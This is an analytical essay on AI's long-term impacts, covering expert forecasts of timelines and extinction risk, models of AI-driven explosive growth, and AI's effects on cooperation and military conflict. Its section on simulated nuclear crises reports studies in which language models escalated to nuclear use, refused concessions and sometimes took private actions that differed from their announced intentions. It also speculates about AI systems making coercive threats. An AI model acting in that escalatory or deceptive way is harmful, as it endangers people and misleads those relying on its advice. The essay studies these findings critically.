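AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the full range of responses, with "very high" confidence, and merging the two sets of answers, with only "moderate" confidence. Showing the range seems clearly right. But merging would produce a single date between the two sets' dates without revealing which question people had understood better.

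The wording of the question also changes the answer. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which produced an estimate of 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which produced an estimate of 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted both equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

The extinction figures have a similar problem. In 2023, one random group gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen *because humans couldn't control AI*. A specific way for something to happen can't be more likely than the thing itself, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Mentioning loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A related study that Grace and colleagues cite found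 a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

Portfolio mentions a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

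### Who gets asked, and who answers

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. In the most extreme case, where no non-respondent would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the 58% of respondents who did would make up less than 9% of everyone contacted.

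In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that selection bias is so extreme. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people left when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a committed minority isn't driving the result. It is weaker evidence about people who ignore surveys altogether, though it's not obvious why their views on extinction would be radically different.

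Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the results would depend on who was invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since pessimists may never have entered it. Surveys could also err in the other direction. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. The company researchers see unreleased systems but have a financial and personal stake in AI's importance, so it's unclear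 whose views should count for more.

### A five-year forecast from 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their ratings. Sharing reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions, and anonymity reduces the influence of famous experts. The three rounds, held in late 2025, covered harms up to late 2030.

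The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Among the most severe risks, the highest probability Saeri and colleagues report is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

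The 24 risks clearly aren't independent. An AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Readers who combine the business-as-usual figures as if the risks were independent will get at least an 89% chance of one or more AI catastrophes by late 2030. The panel never gave a total, and the overlap makes it hard to say what its total would have been.

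"Catastrophe" also has an unusually broad meaning here. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. A loss of that size could easily have no effect on the world in 2126. The scale puts authoritarian lock-in at the same top level, although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. An expert who expected an expensive market crash and one who expected a permanent dictatorship could therefore have given the same rating. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

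The study is therefore much more useful for deciding which risks need attention before 2030 than for estimating long-term impacts. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

One advantage of the short horizon is that someone can check in 2031 whether the catastrophes happened. People who forecast the world of 2126 won't find out how accurate they were, so they can't learn from the results as weather forecasters do when they see the next day whether it rained. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast poorly in other fields.

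Some shorter-term forecasts have been compared with results, and most of these comparisons show that people expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier predictions. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he finds his own predictions were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that AI's benchmark scores had exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

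The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern. In 2016 the 50% date for machines that could do every task was 2061, or 45 years away. By 2024 it was 18 years away, although only eight years had passed. A good forecaster's revisions should move the date later about as often as earlier, so three revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late. But three is a small number, and mostly different people answered each time. Surveys rarely follow the same respondents, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed 49 researchers over three years.

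Success on short-term questions may not show who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two groups could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores would soon lead to machines that can do everything. Lock-in is even harder to forecast, because it also depends on how governments, armies and voters would react to such machines.

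One way around the missing feedback is to ask experts to predict what other experts will later think. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking its expert panel on AI what share of the panel will say in 2030 that AI has most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected it after criticism. An expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects a quarter of the panel to say it was, would answer 25% to the institute's question while putting the probability of the rapid scenario at 0%.

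## Faster science and economic growth

Clarke and Whittlestone trace most of the dramatic changes in humanity's path at least partly to scientific or technological breakthroughs, such as the steam engine and modern medicine. They think perhaps the most important way AI could change science is by drastically speeding it up.

### Four routes to faster science

They describe four routes by which AI could speed science up:

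- AI tools make each scientist more productive, for example by helping with literature reviews.
- AI takes over work in making consumer goods, and some of the people it frees become scientists.
- AI makes the economy grow, which leaves more money for science.
- AI systems do the research themselves, including coming up with ideas and running experiments.

Automated research could matter far more than better tools, extra scientists or extra money, because those all still leave people doing the work. Like Hanson's ems, trained AI systems are quick to copy, and the copies can work in parallel, day and night. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, since revised) estimates that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human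 ones. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months, so five more years at the same pace would be enough for 640 million. The assumption about software is a big one, because AI systems still need far more data to learn than the brain does.

Automating only part of the process can also remove a bottleneck. Biologists struggled for years to predict how proteins fold because there were too many possibilities to test. The AI system AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough by searching a vast number of them, although people still chose the problem.

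How much research AI can do by itself is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how well AI can do AI research. AI agents have beaten the best known results on some optimisation problems, and they generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for such tasks, but they often fail at complex debugging. One study cited in the paper found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, while another found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. AI seems to do best where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and many parts of mathematics. A computer can't easily check whether a drug works, so success in mathematics is limited evidence about medicine.

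### Breakthroughs that only come sooner

A breakthrough that only comes sooner than it otherwise would have, like Edison's light bulb, may make no difference in the long run. Clarke and Whittlestone see two ways for faster science to have lasting effects. AI might enable something that human scientists would never have achieved, perhaps the end of all disease. Or a breakthrough might come early enough to avert a catastrophe, as a vaccine would if it arrived before a pandemic. Better energy storage could similarly reduce the chance of catastrophic climate change, but only if it came in time.

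Clarke and Whittlestone also suggest that slowing or reversing ageing could make the world better at every point in the future. This seems too strong if human scientists would have done it by 2200 without AI. If AI did it in 2050, the benefit to people alive in the intervening 150 years would be enormous, but the world after 2200 might be much the same as it would have been anyway, unless some of the people saved were still alive. Clarke and Whittlestone leave open how many kinds of breakthrough would have lasting effects.

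### When capital can replace labour

Economists often describe an economy's output with this formula:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *α* is about one third, because capital receives about a third of all income. Doubling the machines without adding workers therefore raises output by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Raising output by another 26% would require doubling the machines again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that this is why standard models predict that output per person stops growing unless technology improves.

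The picture changes if machines can do everything workers do. Trammell and Korinek's simplest version is

*Y* = *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*

where *B* is the productivity of human workers. Once there are enough machines, the human term hardly matters, and doubling the machines doubles output. Machines can also build more machines. If each produces its own cost in output every year, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of machines wear out annually, the economy grows at 20% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 45%. So steady improvements in technology, which today produce steady growth, would make growth itself speed up.

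Land and raw materials would slow this down, since machines can't make more of them. But Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%, and people use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, discusses a simple model in which long-run growth per person equals the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − capital's share of income). If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% a year with a capital share of 33%, and 20% with a share of 95%.

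However, the same model implies that growth and capital's share of income should have risen as factories automated, yet both stayed roughly stable in the United States for most of the 20th century.

### Two estimates of how fast

Robin Hanson made one of the earliest estimates of AI's effect on economic growth. His 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* compares an economy in which computers only assist workers with one in which they can also replace them. He assumes that the human population grows at 1.5% a year, general technology improves at 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, output grows at 4.3% a year without machine intelligence, doubling every 16 years, and at 45% a year with it, doubling every 18 months.

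Most of the difference comes from computer prices. Once computers can do people's jobs, labour gets cheaper as fast as hardware does. If prices halved only every five years, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 21% a year, far beyond anything the world economy has experienced. He calls his assumptions conservative because, in his main model, technology doesn't improve faster when the economy booms.

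Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite Hanson's result as 40%, slightly below his own figure. They call growth "explosive" when world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30%. One of their arguments does not depend on technology improving. They estimate that the computing needed to match one worker's brain would cost about $15,000, and calculate that growth would pass 30% a year if the economy saved about 20% of its output, as Western countries have done at times.

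But the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. If a body and its upkeep raised the cost to $50,000, the same formula would require saving about 46% of output. By this argument, cheap thinking alone isn't enough for explosive growth, although cheaper hardware or better technology would help.

### How automated research feeds back into technology

Automated research adds another loop. More output pays for more machines, some of the machines do research, and better technology raises output again. But new ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Trammell and Korinek write the growth rate of technology as proportional to

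*A*^(−*β*) × *L*^*λ*

where *L* is now the number of researchers. A large *β* means that ideas get harder to find quickly, and a small *λ* means that extra researchers add little, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. What matters most is the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. If research effort permanently rises by 1%, technology eventually rises by about *r*%. The best-known estimate for the US economy, by Bloom and colleagues, is about 0.32.

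Erdil and Besiroglu show that capital's exponent *α* plus *r* must exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating when machines do the research.

- If machines automate only research, *α* stays at about 0.33 and the sum is 0.65. Doubling the machines and the research budget eventually raises output by 57%, so growth slows down unless the population grows.
- If machines automate production too and land gets 5% of income, *α* is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. The same doubling multiplies output by 2.4, which pays for a faster doubling next time.

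On these numbers, automating research wouldn't produce explosive growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion, with important exceptions. They calculate an *r* of about 5 for semiconductors, if chipmakers gained nothing from advances in other industries, and cite estimates above 1 for software. Automated research might therefore accelerate in computing even if the average field showed diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such differences in one model. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a "singularity" within six years, meaning that output approaches infinity in a finite time. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as growth that accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

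Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They warn against much confidence in this forecast, partly because it relies on applying growth models far beyond the data economists have tested them on.

### The bottleneck argument

The most serious objection is that some essential work will stay slow. A research project might take 100 days, 10 of which need people, perhaps to examine patients. Even if AI cut the other 90 days to nothing, the project would still take 10 days, so it would be only ten times faster. In general, if a share *h* of the work stays at human speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster.

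| Share of work at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If humans still do 10% of the work, making the other 90% infinitely fast instead of 100 times faster adds little to the overall speed. A closely related idea in economics is the Baumol effect, in which essential tasks that are hard to automate hold back the whole economy. This could explain why two centuries of automation haven't led to explosive growth.

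A tenfold limit still allows explosive growth for a while. An economy that became ten times as productive in under nine years would grow at over 30% a year until it reached the limit. The limit also assumes that every project needs human and automated work in fixed proportions, but a hospital that is short of doctors can order more automated tests and have fewer consultations. Trammell and Korinek's version of the model allows for such substitution. If the elasticity of substitution (how easily one kind of work can replace the other) is one half, output can rise a hundredfold even if 10% of tasks stay human.

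The 10% may shrink as well. In the same model, automating a constant fraction of the *remaining* human tasks each year produces steady growth, much like that of the 20th century, because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth would accelerate if automation sped up, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. But the last tasks might be the hardest to automate, and new ones keep appearing, such as web development, which didn't exist a century ago.

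How much a bottleneck slows growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. In Hanson's model, if labour that only humans can provide keeps a 5% share of output, the doubling time rises only from 18 months to 27, because his formula lets plentiful machine work make up for scarce human work fairly easily. Anyone who thinks that 5% would almost stop growth must think human work is much harder to replace than Hanson assumes. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many critics name a bottleneck without estimating how much growth it would allow, which seems fair.

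### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average. They forecast the US economy overall, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

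In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory. AI must do all this as cheaply and reliably as people, although laws or habits might still delay its use. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
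|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that an extra percentage point of annual growth would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050. The median economist also expects that, under rapid AI progress, the richest tenth of households will hold 80% of wealth by then, up from 71.2% in 2023. But even the AI experts' 5.3% growth forecast is far below 30%.

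This is striking because the rapid scenario comes close to meeting the condition under which growth models predict explosive growth. The economists mostly pointed to slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to noticeably raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

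Low forecasts are sensible if advanced AI resembles electricity, but less so if it can replace most workers, which no earlier technology has done. The survey also didn't ask about the years from 2030 to 2044, so it could miss a temporary burst of growth then. The median forecasts don't show how wide the uncertainty is. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% in 2045–49.

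Some economists expect much less growth. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that realistic near-term use of AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks AI currently affects either have low value or are ones it can't yet do reliably. This estimate is compatible with Hanson's 45%, since the two assume very different machines.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

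Economic statistics might give little warning of faster growth. Trammell and Korinek find no sign of an acceleration in them, but point out that this is what we should expect if research takes off first. AI research itself is a better place to look for early signs. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Jack Clark of Anthropic, argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a person a few hours, and that recent systems can often complete such tasks.

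Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the process could sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even without more human researchers or more chips. Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models:

1. Raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
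3. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. One extra point would then lead to about 0.6 of another, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. This feedback boosts progress substantially but doesn't become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold with a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. In that model, AI can improve very quickly while the number stays below 1, so fast progress isn't proof of a self-sustaining loop.

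The 9% and the 15% are both uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. Using it in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows threefold but research effort has been growing fivefold each year, the threshold rises to about 22%. Faster growth in effort is plausible, since OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

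An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might get much better at optimising code without getting much better at running a hospital or designing a bridge. The acceleration might stall within AI research too. For example, if the software that runs a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, even a far more intelligent AI could at most double that efficiency.

### Why speed alone is neither good nor bad

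Advances in biology that help people design drugs can also help them design dangerous pathogens. Clarke and Whittlestone worry that AI could let people with little expertise make pathogens from easily available materials. More speculatively, they mention atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed way to build objects from extremely small parts. It could make weapons much easier to produce, but nobody knows whether it is feasible.

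If AI sped up every step of every technology equally, protective technologies would still arrive in the same order relative to dangerous ones, and any dangerous gap would be shorter. But technologies have different bottlenecks, so AI could change that order. For example, suppose a weapon needs 20 years of research, and a defence needs 10 years of research plus 5 years of trials and factory building. Without AI, the defence is ready 5 years before the weapon. If AI makes research ten times faster but leaves trials and construction unchanged, the weapon arrives after 2 years and the defence after 6, which leaves the world exposed for 4 years. If the bottlenecks were reversed, AI would make the world safer. Whether faster science is good therefore depends on which parts of which technologies speed up, and the growth models don't distinguish vaccines from weapons.

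Law is another slow step. Clarke and Whittlestone describe the *pacing problem*, the tendency of new technologies to spread faster than governments can regulate them. Technology companies know more about their products than regulators do and can pay much higher salaries. Interest groups lobby to keep the subsidies and loopholes they benefit from. Governments also struggle to predict a technology's effects while those effects are still easy to change (the Collingridge dilemma).

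Automated research would make all this worse. If a law takes three years to pass and a new generation of the technology it regulates appears every three years, the law is one generation out of date when it takes effect, but the gap grows to twelve generations if a new one appears every three months. Regulators could use AI to draft rules faster, but consultations, votes and court cases would still take time.

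Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of New York in the late 19th century, where unregulated power lines spread through the city and caused a cluster of deaths. The city survived and could regulate the lines afterwards. People might not get that chance after an engineered pandemic, so if the law lags by a few years, the effects could last for centuries.

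## Cooperation and conflict

National laws apply only within a country's borders, so dealing with dangers such as an engineered pandemic also requires rival governments to cooperate. Clarke and Whittlestone think a flourishing long-term future will probably take far more global cooperation than exists today. Without it, everyone has to keep spending on weapons and economic competition or lose to those who do.

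### How AI could help rivals cooperate

Few researchers have explored AI's uses for cooperation in depth. Clarke and Whittlestone take four ideas from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues:

- Machine translation could help people in different countries find common ground.
- AI could help design mechanisms that reward people for sharing information truthfully.
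- AI could help write precise commitment contracts. One example is an assurance contract for nuclear disarmament, under which each state disarms only if enough others do.
- AI could search through many possible institutions and predict which norms would work best.

Translation helps with misunderstandings, but governments that understand each other perfectly can still go to war. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 15. Each can expect 50 − 15 = 35 from war, so both would do better with a peaceful split, such as 60 for A and 40 for B.

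One obstacle is that the two sides may misjudge their chances of winning. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 55 from war, and no split of 100 gives both 55. An honest comparison of their forces would correct this, but each side gains from exaggerating its strength and may want to keep its best weapons secret. An AI system that both sides trusted could perhaps examine the secret data and report only the odds.

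### The commitment problem

States that agree about the odds can still fail to make peace if the odds are about to change. Suppose A will have a new military AI system next year that raises its chance of winning to 90%. B could then expect only 10 − 15 = −5 from war, so it would rather give up the whole territory than fight, and A could demand all of it. Leaving aside what the territory yields in the meantime, the outcomes are:

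| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 35 | 35 |
| A promises a 60–40 split and keeps to it | 60 | 40 |
| A promises a 60–40 split and breaks it next year | 100 | 0 |

B knows that A will gain 40 by breaking its promise. So B attacks this year, and both states get 35 even though both prefer the split. A might be sincere when it makes the promise, but B cannot enforce it once A is stronger.

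A credible commitment changes the result. If A deposited assets worth more than 40 with a third party and would lose them by breaking the deal, it would no longer gain by cheating. B does better by accepting the deal as long as A is more than 87.5% likely to keep its word, because 87.5% of 40 is 35. If A offered B 60 instead, a likelihood of about 58% would be enough, but A would then gain 60 by cheating, so deterring it would take a larger deposit.

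Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI systems could become better than people at making credible commitments. For example, A might build its military AI to refuse any order to seize the territory, and let B inspect it. B would have to confirm that A deploys the same system it showed the inspectors, can't retrain it and has no second system. In 2022, researchers lacked methods even for checking whether a system had learned the goals its developers intended, which is easier than convincing an enemy.

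### How AI could make conflict worse

AI might lead to new weapons, either by speeding up research or by being part of the weapons themselves. Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which lethal autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe. But they think the spread of these weapons would raise the risk of such a catastrophe, and that successfully making rules for them would be useful practice for governing more advanced AI.

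Armies might also fear being slower than their rivals and hand decisions to AI before it is reliable. At the tactical level, automated border patrols might fire on each other by accident, and the exchange could grow into a war that neither government chose. At the strategic level, a system for predicting conflict could wrongly warn of an imminent attack.

Even a very reliable warning system will eventually raise a false alarm. If the chance of one is 1 in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about two in three. Officials would probably discover the mistake if they had a day to check, but might not if they had five minutes. Automation is likely to make military decisions faster and more complex even when people still make them, so keeping a human in the loop is only a partial safeguard.

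AI could also threaten the forces that states rely on for nuclear retaliation. A surprise attack makes little sense if the victim's surviving weapons can destroy the attacker. AI might help an attacker find hidden launchers or disable an enemy's nuclear command systems with cyberattacks. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines, and a rival has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the rival has only about a 35% chance of destroying all ten, and a single survivor could still destroy several cities. So AI would have to be extremely good at finding submarines before a first strike became safe. But the chances aren't independent if one new method reveals every submarine at once. A country that merely suspects its rival has such a method might put its forces on higher alert, or use them early in a crisis.

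Finally, AI might lead states to fight over chip factories, raw materials and data centres. An enemy could do great damage by attacking a few data centres, and a government with a powerful but vulnerable military AI might use it early to avoid losing it. AI could also make it harder to tell who launched an attack, which would reduce the consequences for the attacker.

Some of these mechanisms could also have the opposite effect, since better sensors could expose preparations for a surprise attack. The commitment problem is harder to dismiss, because rapid AI progress could itself shift the odds. A state that expects to fall permanently behind has the same reason as B to attack early.

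### Conflict between AI systems

Clarke and Whittlestone's published survey leaves out conflict between AI systems, though such conflict could have the same causes as conflict between governments. Two powerful systems might fight because neither can commit to a settlement, or because each has private information about its chances of winning and a reason to misrepresent it. They might be better than governments at avoiding conflict if each could inspect how the other works.

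However, transparency would make threats more credible as well as promises. A system that could prove it would carry out a threat, even if doing so would seriously harm it, would have more reason to make one. Something similar may already apply to weapons under human command. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

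In the worst case, an AI might threaten to create enormous numbers of suffering digital minds to extract concessions from anyone who cares about them. This scenario is much more speculative than an accidental border war. It requires that digital minds can suffer, and that AI systems, or people using them, control enough resources to create such minds on a huge scale.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

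Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

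In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one of them. In the other two, an accident pushed an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

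GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of the games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked eight models single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or conflict. In these 76, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The models answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios, but recommended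 nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

The 95% and 2% figures differ partly because a game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices across the two sides, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per choice would lead to at least one use in about 47% of games. The setting may explain the rest of the difference. His models faced opponents who also escalated, they could win or lose, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again.

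The models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this gap bias, because it might reflect real differences in the countries' strategies.

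GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but the multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which is roughly what an assurance contract offers.

Neither study shows what a government would do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to draft options than to choose one. The results also don't show that these models are more aggressive than human leaders, because neither study tested people on the same scenarios. Both cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it used older models. Even the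 2026 models are no longer the most capable, and a model may treat a fictional war differently from a real one.

The findings about instability are more useful because they don't depend on knowing the right answer. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question, a general who asks once can't tell whether the answer is well reasoned or due to chance.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Two months later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing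 advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

A communication channel between governments could help with accidents. In Payne's games the other side saw only a sudden attack, whereas a real government could call to explain that the attack was an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing, so the caller would need evidence, such as records of what its systems did.

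Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi in more general terms, as wanting to keep AI "under human control".

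This promise has the same weakness as A's, because neither country can easily see whether the other's commanders weigh a machine's advice for an hour or approve it in two seconds. Both also have a reason to rush this review. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine.

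Bessent treats the race for better AI and the agreement on human control as separate matters. That works only as long as neither side believes human control is slowing it down.

### When a conflict has a long-term impact

Most conflicts wouldn't have a long-term impact. A clash between automated border patrols that killed 5,000 people would be terrible, but the world of 2126 might be much the same as if it had never happened. A conflict is more likely to have lasting effects in three cases.

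- **Catastrophe.** A nuclear war might do damage from which civilisation never fully recovers.
- **A lasting victor.** The winner might use AI to make its rule permanent.
- **Lost capacity to handle other dangers.** Conflict erodes trust, and rivals who no longer share data on disease outbreaks might miss the start of a pandemic.

The last of these doesn't require a war. If decades of hostility raised the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the total chance over 50 years would rise from about 5% to about 10%, even if the two rivals never fought each other.

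Cooperation can likewise have lasting effects even if it ends, for instance if a treaty prevents a catastrophe before a later government abandons it.

### Is the trend still negative?

Clarke and Whittlestone judged in 2022 that AI was more likely to have negative than positive long-term impacts on cooperation and conflict. They saw capabilities that make conflict more likely or more severe getting more focus and investment than capabilities that improve cooperation. They gave no figures for either.

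Some later evidence supports them. In *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, Frudd (2026) reports that the US secretary of war has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd also quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is his term for AI. If China's leaders believe this too, whichever country is losing has a strong reason to act before the other wins.

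The amount invested in a use of AI is an imperfect guide to its effects. Companies didn't build language models to improve diplomacy, but the models translate well, which could help negotiators. A hotline costs very little compared with a fleet of drones, and it could prevent a war that the drones would otherwise trigger.

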